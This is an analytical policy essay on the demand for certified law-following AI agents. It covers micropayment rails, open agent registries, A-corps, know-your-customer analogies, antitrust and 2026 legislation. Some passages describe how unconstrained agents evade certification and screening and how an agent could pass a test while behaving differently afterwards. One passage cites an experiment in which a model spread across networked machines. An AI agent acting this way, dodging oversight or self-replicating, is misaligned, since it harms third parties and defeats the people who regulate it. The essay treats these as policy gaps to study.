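AI agents account for only part of that trade, since ordinary scripts can use x402 too. Hodge removed suspicious payments and applied two tests to the remaining $25.6 million. The looser test counted any payer that made small payments of varying size as an agent, which put agents' share at 7.5 per cent, or about $1.9 million. The stricter test also required months of activity and either a public registration or payments to more than one seller, which cut the share to 0.6 per cent, or about $154,000. Hodge concedes that the tests may miss agents that keep buying the same service at the same price.

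Other counts also suggest a small market. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, from a16z crypto, which invests in the industry, compares three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million reported, $3 million on the blockchain, and $1.6 million after removing payments that wallets cycled among themselves. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that volume adjusted in this way had fallen 77 per cent from its peak of $5.15 million in November 2025, which leaves about $1.2 million.

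An owner could not move much lawful trade to a market of this size. Even Hodge's higher estimate, which covers 16 months, is less than a fifth of the $10 million that the owner in the example earns in one year. There is also little to buy. Ling and colleagues found more than 25,000 offers on Base in the protocol's main catalogue, but these led to only 811 recipients, and only 249 of those had ever taken in $10 or more. So x402 currently does little to weaken the fourth premise.

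It matters more to the fifth, because a hidden agent needs data, computing power and access to other AI services, often for a few cents at a time, and x402 sellers offer such things. The hidden agent doesn't need to sell chargers, so an owner could keep its lawful trade on the card networks, under a certified agent, and supply the unconstrained one through x402.

Screening on this route is thin. Hodge notes that owners can declare ownership of their agents' payment addresses but mostly don't, and that no human approves the payments. Banks' usual controls flag large transfers, and these payments are tiny. A facilitator could refuse customers, and the largest handles about 64 per cent of payments on Base, so one company's policy could have a large effect. But Ling and colleagues identified 30 facilitators, so a refused agent could go to another. Almost all the money is in one stablecoin, USDC,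 whose issuer can freeze tokens at a given address. Freezing can stop a known offender, but it doesn't test an agent in advance.

Card networks may bring some of their checks to stablecoins. Mastercard (2026) designed Agent Pay for Machines to settle payments in stablecoins as well as through cards and bank accounts, and promises that "every agent is credentialed". Coinbase, which built x402, is among the first participants. If x402 payments came to require such a credential, a hidden agent would be easier to trace to its owner, but it would not have to be law-following.

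### Open registries, lenient marketplaces and human signatures

An agent that no certifier would pass can still build an impressive record. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, and anyone can register. It specifies three registries, for identities, customers' ratings and independent checks of an agent's work. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

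Xiong and colleagues found more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains, but only 3 to 15 per cent of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file and a working service. The ratings were worse, with between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers on each blockchain behaving like coordinated fake accounts. The rules forbid owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from another wallet. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was an estimated 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

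A counterparty that relied on these ratings would therefore let in unconstrained agents at almost no cost to their owners. A counterparty that wanted evidence that an agent follows the law would look to the third registry, where independent test results could be recorded, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it on the blockchains they studied.

Lenient marketplaces affect the owner's choice by letting it recover some of the profit it loses to refusals. Suppose the charger firm can use marketplaces that require no certification to replace half of the trade it loses. Refusals then cost it half as much, so in the first example the share *s* would have to exceed 24 per cent instead of 12 for the certified agent alone to be the better choice.

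Such a marketplace takes in the unlawful agents that others have turned away. If these agents cheat the marketplace or its customers, it may soon have to refuse them too, as in the example of the power-bank shop. It can tolerate agents that harm only strangers for much longer. Certification is therefore likely to be easiest to avoid for owners whose agents break the law without harming their trading partners.

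The simplest way for owners to get around the demand for certified agents is to have a human take the final step. An employee can read the false listing that the agent wrote and click "publish", and the employee will appear to the marketplace to be the seller. eBay's rule against orders placed without human review even requires buyers to do something like this.

CryptoSlate estimates that each human confirmation costs 3 to 10 cents, assuming that a person's time is worth $25 an hour. That is 3 to 10 times the value of a one-cent purchase, so the method doesn't suit an agent that makes thousands of tiny payments. For larger deals it is very cheap. The $200,000 that certification costs in the example would cover two million confirmations at 10 cents each.

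At that price, the employee spends less than 15 seconds on each one, too little time to check whether a safety claim is true. But a human signature restores one risk that an unconstrained agent removes, since the employee may refuse to sign or later testify.

### The case for expecting owners to switch

Chan and colleagues suggest that certificates might start "races to the top," in which developers would have a reason to build agents with socially useful properties and users would have a reason to choose them.

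The effect on developers could matter more, because most owners will buy an agent instead of building one. If most of a developer's customers need a certificate, it may be cheaper to make every agent follow the law than to maintain a second, unconstrained product. The second product might also hurt the developer's reputation with certifiers. An owner who wanted an unconstrained agent would then have to find another supplier or modify a model.

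For many owners, an unconstrained agent would be too much trouble. Suppose a small shop could earn $3,000 a year from unlawful conduct that its counterparties never see, but would have to pay a specialist $5,000 a year to adapt and maintain the agent. The shop would settle for a law-following agent instead. A small extra cost like this could deter many of the ordinary owners who, O'Keefe and colleagues think, wouldn't mind breaking the law in minor ways, but the owner with $700,000 at stake would still pay the specialist.

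The race also depends on counterparties wanting certificates. Chan and colleagues expect demand to vary, and think it could be high in government and in regulated fields such as health. Elsewhere, a counterparty can sometimes check the work instead of the agent, for instance by running tests on a coding agent's program. Those tests would not show whether the agent copied the program from someone else.

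Lawfare cites "Market-Following AI", a talk by the legal scholar Paul Weitzel, for the view at the workshop that existing markets and laws will constrain AI without new regulation. A company that uses an unconstrained agent risks losing customers and credit, and being sued, whether or not anyone certifies agents. Lawfare also cites the talk, among other sources, for the worry that requiring private agents to follow the law would favour established firms and so concentrate power.

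In the model, these constraints work by reducing *U*. Some participants at the same workshop thought courts could hold an owner responsible for its agent as they hold an employer responsible for an employee. If that cut *U* from $1 million to $100,000, a hidden agent would earn the owner at most $70,000 a year at the same θ, and a modest risk of the owner losing its certified trade would outweigh that. The argument is weakest where *U* is high because nobody discovers the offence, since customers, lenders and courts can't respond to an offence they don't know about.

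Other participants doubted that liability would have this effect, because owners can insure themselves against claims, and insurers may do little to make owners more careful, as with cyber insurance. Lawfare's proceedings note that insurers have begun to sell policies specifically for AI, but that it is too early to tell whether they will gather the data they need.

*Law at the Speed of AI* gives another reason to expect demand to spread. An organisation can refuse unregistered agents immediately, without waiting for others to adopt the same system. It must then register its own agents so that they pass the same test elsewhere. According to the paper, each organisation that does this "adds to the pressure on its counterparties" to register theirs.

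Suppose 100 firms all trade equally with one another, and 12 of them start to require certificates because they supply the government. Another 20 firms will get certified if more than 10 per cent of their trade depends on it, 28 will at 30 per cent, and the remaining 40 will at 50 per cent. If each certified firm refuses uncertified agents, the number of certified firms rises from 12 to 32, then to 60, and then to 100. If only nine firms had started, no others would have followed, because less than 10 per cent of their trade would have depended on certification.

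The weak assumption is that each certified firm immediately starts refusing to deal with uncertified ones. The first 12 would give up trade with 88 partners until some of those became certified, and most firms could not afford that for long. A government could afford it, as could a large buyer whose suppliers have few other customers.

If firms can run two agents, the certificate spreads more easily, because each firm needs only enough trade at risk to cover the certificate's cost. All 100 firms might have a certified agent within a few years, but any firm whose unconstrained agent earned more than it cost, after allowing for the risk of discovery, would still be using that agent too.

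## Where private demand fails and what legal duties would add

Some businesses will ask for assurance about an agent even if no law requires it. Arbel and colleagues expect this mainly from lenders and others who may have to claim money back long after a deal. But they describe four situations in which nobody will ask or asking won't help. They conclude that the law should eventually require agents to act through registered companies and require businesses to check the registration.

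### Four gaps in private demand

The people an agent harms may never have dealt with it. Arbel and colleagues give the examples of a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle and the victim of an AI-generated deepfake. If one of the charger firm's failed chargers sets fire to a block of flats, the family upstairs will have had no chance to ask what kind of agent wrote the listing. A better certificate would help them only if someone who did deal with the firm, such as the marketplace, demanded it, and the marketplace has little reason to do so if the fire costs it nothing.

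An agent may also lie about its credentials, for instance by claiming to act for a reputable company or by presenting another agent's certificate. Tying each certificate to the tested agent's own key would expose most of these lies, but an unconstrained agent that had behaved well in the test would still pass.

Sometimes the counterparty wants secrecy as much as the owner does. Arbel and colleagues mention buyers of illegal goods and money launderers, and the rival that fixes prices with the charger firm is in the same position. Better certificates would not help in these cases because neither side wants to see one.

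Other businesses have no unlawful plans but would rather not know whether the agents they deal with follow the law. Checking costs money and may drive customers away, and a business that never checks can later claim ignorance. A print shop that receives the firm's order for 4,000 false safety stickers may reason this way. A cheaper certificate would remove the excuse that checking is too expensive, but the shop would still have a reason not to check, because it would look worse if it saw a failed test and printed the stickers anyway. A legal duty to check would change this, since a court could then penalise the shop for not checking.

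### Companies that AI agents run

As a remedy, *How to Count AIs* proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company owned by identifiable humans and run by AI agents. If the charger firm set one up, an order for adapters would go as follows.

1. The owners register the A-corp. A national registry records who owns it and the public keys of its managers.
2. The owners give the main private key to a managing agent, which can then do anything the law allows the company to do.
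3. The managing agent gives narrower permissions to other agents. The buying agent, for example, may commit the company to orders of up to $10,000 until 30 June.
4. The buying agent signs an order. The factory checks the signature and the permission against the registry in well under a second.
5. If the order exceeds the permission, the check fails, much as a card payment does when it exceeds the cardholder's limit.

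The factory then knows which company placed the order, what the agent may agree to on that company's behalf, and whom to sue. This works well for contracts and payments, which an agent signs so that others will recognise them. It helps less with break-ins, because an agent has no reason to sign those.

Arbel and colleagues would require registration for agents that take economically significant actions. They would bar unregistered agents from the legitimate financial system and punish anyone who presented false credentials. Businesses and platforms would have to check that agents were registered, and those that didn't could share liability for any damage the agents caused. A lighter version would apply only to high-risk areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

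Shared liability could lead the print shop to check orders even though it would rather not know. Suppose a check costs $2 per order, one order in 1,000 leads to fires that cause $500,000 of damage, and the victims have a 1 per cent chance of tracing the stickers to the shop. Without shared liability, the shop saves $2 by not checking. If it could be held liable for all the damage, each unchecked order would cost it $5 on average, so checking would be cheaper.

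But the shop would check only that the agent acts for a registered company and has permission to place the order. The charger firm's agent passes both checks, so the shop can print the false safety marks and still meet its duty.

Arbel and colleagues expect the threat of damages to keep A-corps lawful anyway, but a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an A-corp with $50,000 can save $10,000 by skipping a safety test, but skipping it creates a 5 per cent chance of causing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $50,000, but the company's expected loss is only $2,500, so it skips the test. It would need more than $200,000 in assets for the test to be worth paying for.

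One proposal would raise that stake by requiring a surety bond, which guarantees payment up to a fixed sum. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Werbach suggests three levels of registration for agents, and the highest would require such a bond. In this example, a bond of more than $150,000 would be enough, as long as the company itself stood to lose the money. The bond could also compensate strangers such as the family upstairs, if its terms let them claim.

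The law would have to go further to ensure that agents act lawfully. The registry could admit an agent only after it had passed a test on named laws, and the print shop would have to confirm that the result was still valid. The registry would also need the power to suspend an agent on evidence that it had obeyed an unlawful order. Registration would then have all the difficulties of testing, and errors would do more harm, because a lawful agent that failed the compulsory test would have to stop working. After failing a private test, it could still work for counterparties that didn't ask for a certificate.

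Registration also can't stop an agent that steals what it needs instead of buying it. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an experiment by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines in a network in four out of five trials, after the researchers had made breaking in trivial. A registry could lead businesses to refuse such an agent when it tried to buy computing power or sell its work. The paper concedes that preventing the break-ins is a matter for network security.

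Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, is considering something similar to the A-corp. In Fortune (2026), Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, the head of the legal AI company Norm Ai, proposed an "artificial intelligence company". The company could sue and be sued, and an AI agent would manage its daily affairs. The state would first test these companies in a supervised trial, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026). The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out a conflict of interest, since one author would run the scheme and the other founded the firm building it.

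The proposal could weaken owners' reasons to choose a law-following agent. Jenkins (2026) notes that the bill is meant to help shield owners from liability for what their agents do, and asks why anyone would want that. A draft from the Delaware General Assembly (2026) defines a counterparty as an entity that transacts with one of these companies during the trial, which would exclude a stranger whose home burns down.

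### What happened when banks had to check their customers

Arbel and colleagues use banks' know-your-customer rules as the model for the duty to check. Before a US bank opens an account for a person, it must collect a name, address, date of birth and identification number, and check them well enough to reasonably believe it knows who the customer is. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify the people who own or control the company. The bank then monitors the account and reports suspicious transactions. Most of these steps establish identity, and the bank looks for unlawful conduct only when it monitors the account.

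The effect on crime is hard to measure, but the available figures are discouraging. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze much less than 1 per cent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2 per cent. This suggests that criminals who get past the checks usually keep their money, though the figures don't show how many criminals the checks deter from using banks.

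Some businesses also neglect the duty when nobody enforces it. For their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up companies for them. In nearly half of the replies, firms didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent they didn't ask for any. Firms in tax havens were stricter than firms in rich countries, so the written rules were a poor predictor of what firms did.

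Banks that feared penalties dropped whole classes of customers, a practice called de-risking. It has affected correspondent banking, in which one bank makes payments for another in a country or currency the second can't reach directly. Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar, writing for the Bank for International Settlements in 2020, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20 per cent between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments grew. Low profits probably contributed, but banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. Honest businesses in those countries can struggle to pay suppliers abroad or receive payment for exports.

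The same could happen to agents from little-known developers. Suppose a payment company earns $8 a year from each agent, and a check costs $1 for an agent from a large developer but $20 for one from a developer it has never dealt with. It will refuse every agent that costs $20 to check, even if all of them obey the law. Shared liability would give the company another reason to refuse them if it had to pay for damage even after a proper check. A law could protect businesses that had made the check, and a common registry could reduce the cost of checking.

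### Who strong gatekeeping could shut out

Certification is hardest for small developers to afford because much of its cost is fixed. To recover $200,000 a year, a developer with a million customers would have to charge each of them 20 cents a year, while one with 1,000 customers would have to charge $200. Self-certification would be cheaper, but a developer's own word is weak evidence that its agents follow the law.

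Networks and marketplaces could also use a safety requirement to favour their own agents. Amazon, which sells its own AI shopping tools, would gain another reason to exclude rivals if it controlled the test. Tech Policy Press argues that independent agents could counterbalance large platforms by finding users the best deals and helping them avoid manipulative designs, but a strict gatekeeper could prevent that.

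The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, tries to limit this power. The June discussion draft, published as the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers. They would have to admit agents that users had authorised, on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and offer rival agents an interface equivalent to the one their own agents use. A platform could refuse an agent if

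- its provider hadn't registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency,
- it repeatedly facilitated fraudulent or malicious activity,
- the customer had withdrawn consent, or
- it failed the platform's reasonable privacy and security standards.

A platform that refused on privacy or security grounds would have to explain its decision and report it to the FTC. The provider would have a short period to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days, and could appeal.

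This is close to the Certified Delegation that Zhang and Xu propose. It could also hinder private demand for law-following agents, because the listed conditions do not include a certificate of law-following. A marketplace that required one might have to defend it as a security standard. The draft also treats a person who runs her own agent as a provider, so she would have to register too, although the FTC could accept her own declaration of compliance.

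Another objection concerns privacy. Arbel and colleagues reply that people who shop for themselves would face no new checks, and that an agent's credential would identify its A-corp without revealing the A-corp's owner to the shop. They compare this with a card payment, where the bank knows who the cardholder is and reveals it only when the law requires. But they also write that A-corps "publicly tie AI actions to known humans". An owner's privacy would depend on how much of the registry the public could read. Even without names, shops could link all of an A-corp's purchases.

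A final worry is that agents and gatekeepers would enforce unjust laws. If a government banned reports on a protest, a law-following agent might refuse to help a journalist publish one, and a payment network might drop any agent that agreed to help. O'Keefe and colleagues answer part of this objection by limiting the duty to the most important laws and letting agents take some legal risk. They also rely on the legitimacy of democratically enacted laws. That argument is weak for dictatorships, yet a worldwide payment network would have to decide whether its standard included their laws.

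Gatekeepers can also go further than the law. In December 2010, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret US documents, although no court had convicted it of a crime. A legal duty that named the relevant laws and let anyone refused service appeal would constrain gatekeepers more than letting each network set its own conditions.

### Competition law and joint refusals

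If every card network refused uncertified agents, their owners would have few alternatives. But an agreement among the networks to do this could be unlawful. Under US competition law, a company acting alone may usually choose whom to deal with, but courts are suspicious of competitors who jointly refuse someone's business.

A good purpose is not enough to make a joint boycott lawful. In the 1930s, a group of American dress designers refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), holding that the boycott would be unlawful even if copying were against the law. By the same reasoning, card networks could not justify a joint boycott merely by showing that the agents they excluded broke the law.

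Certification can raise the same problem. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had unfairly denied its burner a seal of approval, and that gas companies refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), it held that a group's refusal to deal is automatically illegal only in some cases, such as when the group has market power or controls something competitors need. In other cases, courts weigh the benefits of the refusal against the harm to competition.

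The major card networks have enough market power that they should worry about this. Their safest course would be to publish an objective test, open it to every developer and let each network decide for itself whether to require it. The Know Your Agent plan from Ant International, Mastercard and Visa partly follows this approach, since each network will keep its own approval process.

In the European Union, even a dominant platform acting alone can break the law by refusing access. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that Google could have abused its dominant position by keeping another company's app for finding car-charging points off Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. A platform may defend such a refusal by showing that access would endanger its security, but this might be harder to show if it refused an agent for lacking a certificate that it follows the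 law.

Congress could exempt joint safety measures from competition law, but the idea has opponents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that at a September 2026 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley rejected proposals that he said would give AI companies an antitrust exemption and a role in writing the rules. A legal duty to check agents would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because the law would require each network to refuse unregistered agents and competitors would not need to agree to do so.

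### What the law required in late 2026

No US or EU law in force in late 2026 appears to require an ordinary merchant to check who runs an AI agent, let alone whether the agent follows the law. The closest duties concern sellers. The US INFORM Consumers Act requires online marketplaces to verify the identity of high-volume sellers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but small marketplaces to collect each business's identity details, and its promise to offer only products that comply with EU law, before letting it sell.

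In the EU, the charger firm would therefore have had to promise to obey the law before its agent posted any listings. The law thus requires a counterparty, here the marketplace, to ask about lawfulness. But the promise concerns the firm and its products, and the marketplace can accept it without testing the agent.

The AI AGENT Act would come closer, but it was still before a Senate committee when Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, analysed it. The bill would give platforms the right to refuse unregistered agents but would not require them to do so. An independent body could certify an agent, and the FTC would then presume that the agent met its duties unless someone proved otherwise. The draft would disqualify a certifier that earned most of its income from a single agent provider or platform, which would partly reduce certifiers' dependence on the companies they examine.

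Those duties mostly protect the agent's user. The agent must guard her data, keep records, avoid foreseeable harm to her and follow her directions. The draft's list doesn't require it to refuse her unlawful orders. An agent that falsely claimed a student discount for her would serve her well, and the platform could exclude it only after discovering that it had done so repeatedly. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority.

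Other proposals in Congress concern owners, operators and developers more than counterparties. The AI Agent Accountability Act would extend liability for hacking to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage, and to developers who fail to take reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would require AI-powered web crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose (MediaPost, *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots*, 2026). *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) mentions two July bills that would require developers of advanced AI to undergo independent evaluation or to keep the ability to shut their systems down.

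State laws mostly assign responsibility after harm has occurred. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). This matters because agency law could let an owner reduce its liability by not controlling its agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's warning that an owner's liability may depend on how much control it has over the agent. California's rule removes one defence, but the victim could still lose.

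Contracts may move the cost again. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. That gives customers a reason to want an agent that obeys the law, at least where its offences are likely to be discovered.

EU law gives strangers more protection. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers of defective software liable without proof of fault. The directive also covers ordinary goods, so if the charger's maker were outside the EU, the family upstairs could probably claim against the charger firm as the importer, whichever agent wrote the listing. The EU AI Act divides duties among the companies that build, modify and use AI systems, but it does not require businesses that deal with an agent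 to inspect it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards, has worked on agents' identity and authority. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a concept paper about applying existing identity standards to AI agents within organisations. The AI AGENT Act would have NIST identify or write standards for limited and revocable permissions, proof of registration, and records of what agents do. The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask NIST for standards to help organisations find, verify, monitor and control agents on their networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, compares this to a driver's licence, but getting a licence requires passing a test on the rules of the road, and the standards he describes would mainly show who built an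 agent and what it is doing.

A duty to check agents could also arise without a new statute. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that once a tool does a job better than people and at reasonable cost, the law tends to treat using it as part of proper care. Australian authorities, for example, took the bank Westpac and the casino company Crown to court over inadequate automated monitoring of transactions. If checking an agent's certificate became cheap and reliable, a court might find a marketplace negligent for not doing it. That would probably take years, and the test itself would have to become reliable first.

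Government purchasing could create demand sooner. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following agents is strongest in government, partly because legal immunities often protect the state and its officials from lawsuits. A US national security memorandum of June 2026, quoted in *Law at the Speed of AI*, calls for AI that operates "in accordance with applicable laws, government policies, and guidance". That phrase states a goal but doesn't specify a test that a supplier could use to prove its AI meets it.

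The US government has also made a model's behaviour a condition of purchase. Executive Order 14319, from July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and to include those principles in their contracts. Agencies could also require a supplier's agents to pass a named test of law-following, but no US purchasing rule appears to include such a requirement.
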